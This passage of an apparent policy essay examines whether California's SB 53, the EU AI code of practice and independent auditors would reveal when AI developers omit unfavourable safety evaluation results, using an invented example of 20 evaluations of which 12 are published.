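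Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that better public reporting will not be enough, and that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose that independent auditors interview staff and get access to private records, including information about training, computing resources and internal decisions. An auditor with that access could in principle supply every item that readers of the invented card lack.

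### What the law requires

SB 53's main reporting duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new or substantially modified model of this size, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. It can publish these in a system card. The act does not require the company to report how many evaluations it ran, register a list of them in advance or publish complete results, and the duty covers only assessments the company carried out under its own safety framework.

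Two other provisions could discourage selective reporting. Companies must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it reported 12 reassuring tests in a card and concealed a thirteenth that showed a serious danger, but the act does not specify when an omission makes a summary misleading. Companies may also redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. This helps readers only if the document originally included the evaluation, because a company that never included it has no redaction to explain.

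The EU code asks companies to give regulators much more. It is voluntary, and companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, normally by the time they release the model. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and explain how the company ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. It must also keep detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years after release and provide them on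 request.

If the invented evaluations concerned a systemic risk, the AI Office should therefore receive all 20 results. But the company first judges which evaluations are "relevant", and it could sincerely regard a failed run or an abandoned test as irrelevant. The code also does not require companies to register a list of evaluations in advance, although they must define risk levels and the points in development at which they will run lighter tests.

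The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could reveal a faulty judge, but if 4% of attacks succeed, five random examples will include a success only about 18% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples. Because the examples come from within each evaluation, they don't show whether the company left out a whole test.

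The code also generally requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. After release, companies must generally give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This could produce repeat tests whose results are published whether or not the developer likes them. But the evaluators need not choose their tests at random, so their results might not be representative.

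The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies must publish a summarised report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. The summary need only include "high-level descriptions" of the assessment results. The AI Office could therefore know all 20 rates while the public sees 12, and the code does not require anyone to publish how many are missing.

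### Secrecy and confidential disclosure

Developers have legitimate reasons for not publishing everything, such as protecting the content of weapons tests. Even naming a test might draw attention to a promising method. Publishing a full record of successful jailbreaks before the developer had fixed the weaknesses would show people which attacks to try. Results for unreleased variants could reveal how a company trains its models.

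These reasons are much stronger for some disclosures than for others. Test questions and transcripts may be dangerous to publish, but knowing that a developer ran 20 evaluations would hardly help someone build a weapon. A list of the tests is somewhat more sensitive, but a developer could describe them in general terms or register the full list privately.

If some information is too sensitive to publish, a developer could give an auditor all the results and let the auditor publish a statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for sensitive details of individual tests, and the same approach could cover whole evaluations. In the invented example, suppose the auditor confirms that the developer ran 20 evaluations and that none of the eight omitted rates was above 20%. The upper bound on the overall average then falls from 42.4% to 10.4%. If the auditor adds that the omitted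 rates average 12%, readers can calculate that the overall average is 7.2%, still without learning anything about the attacks.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled conditions. They suggest giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while publishing a redacted version. They also describe four levels of assurance, with auditors relying more on information from the company at the lower levels. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. An auditor today could confirm that a card matched the records the developer provided, but not that those records were complete. Records of computing use might help, since evaluations that used a lot of computation would be harder to hide.

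The auditor must also be free to publish the statement whatever it contains. Otherwise readers would have to correct the auditors' findings for selective publication too.
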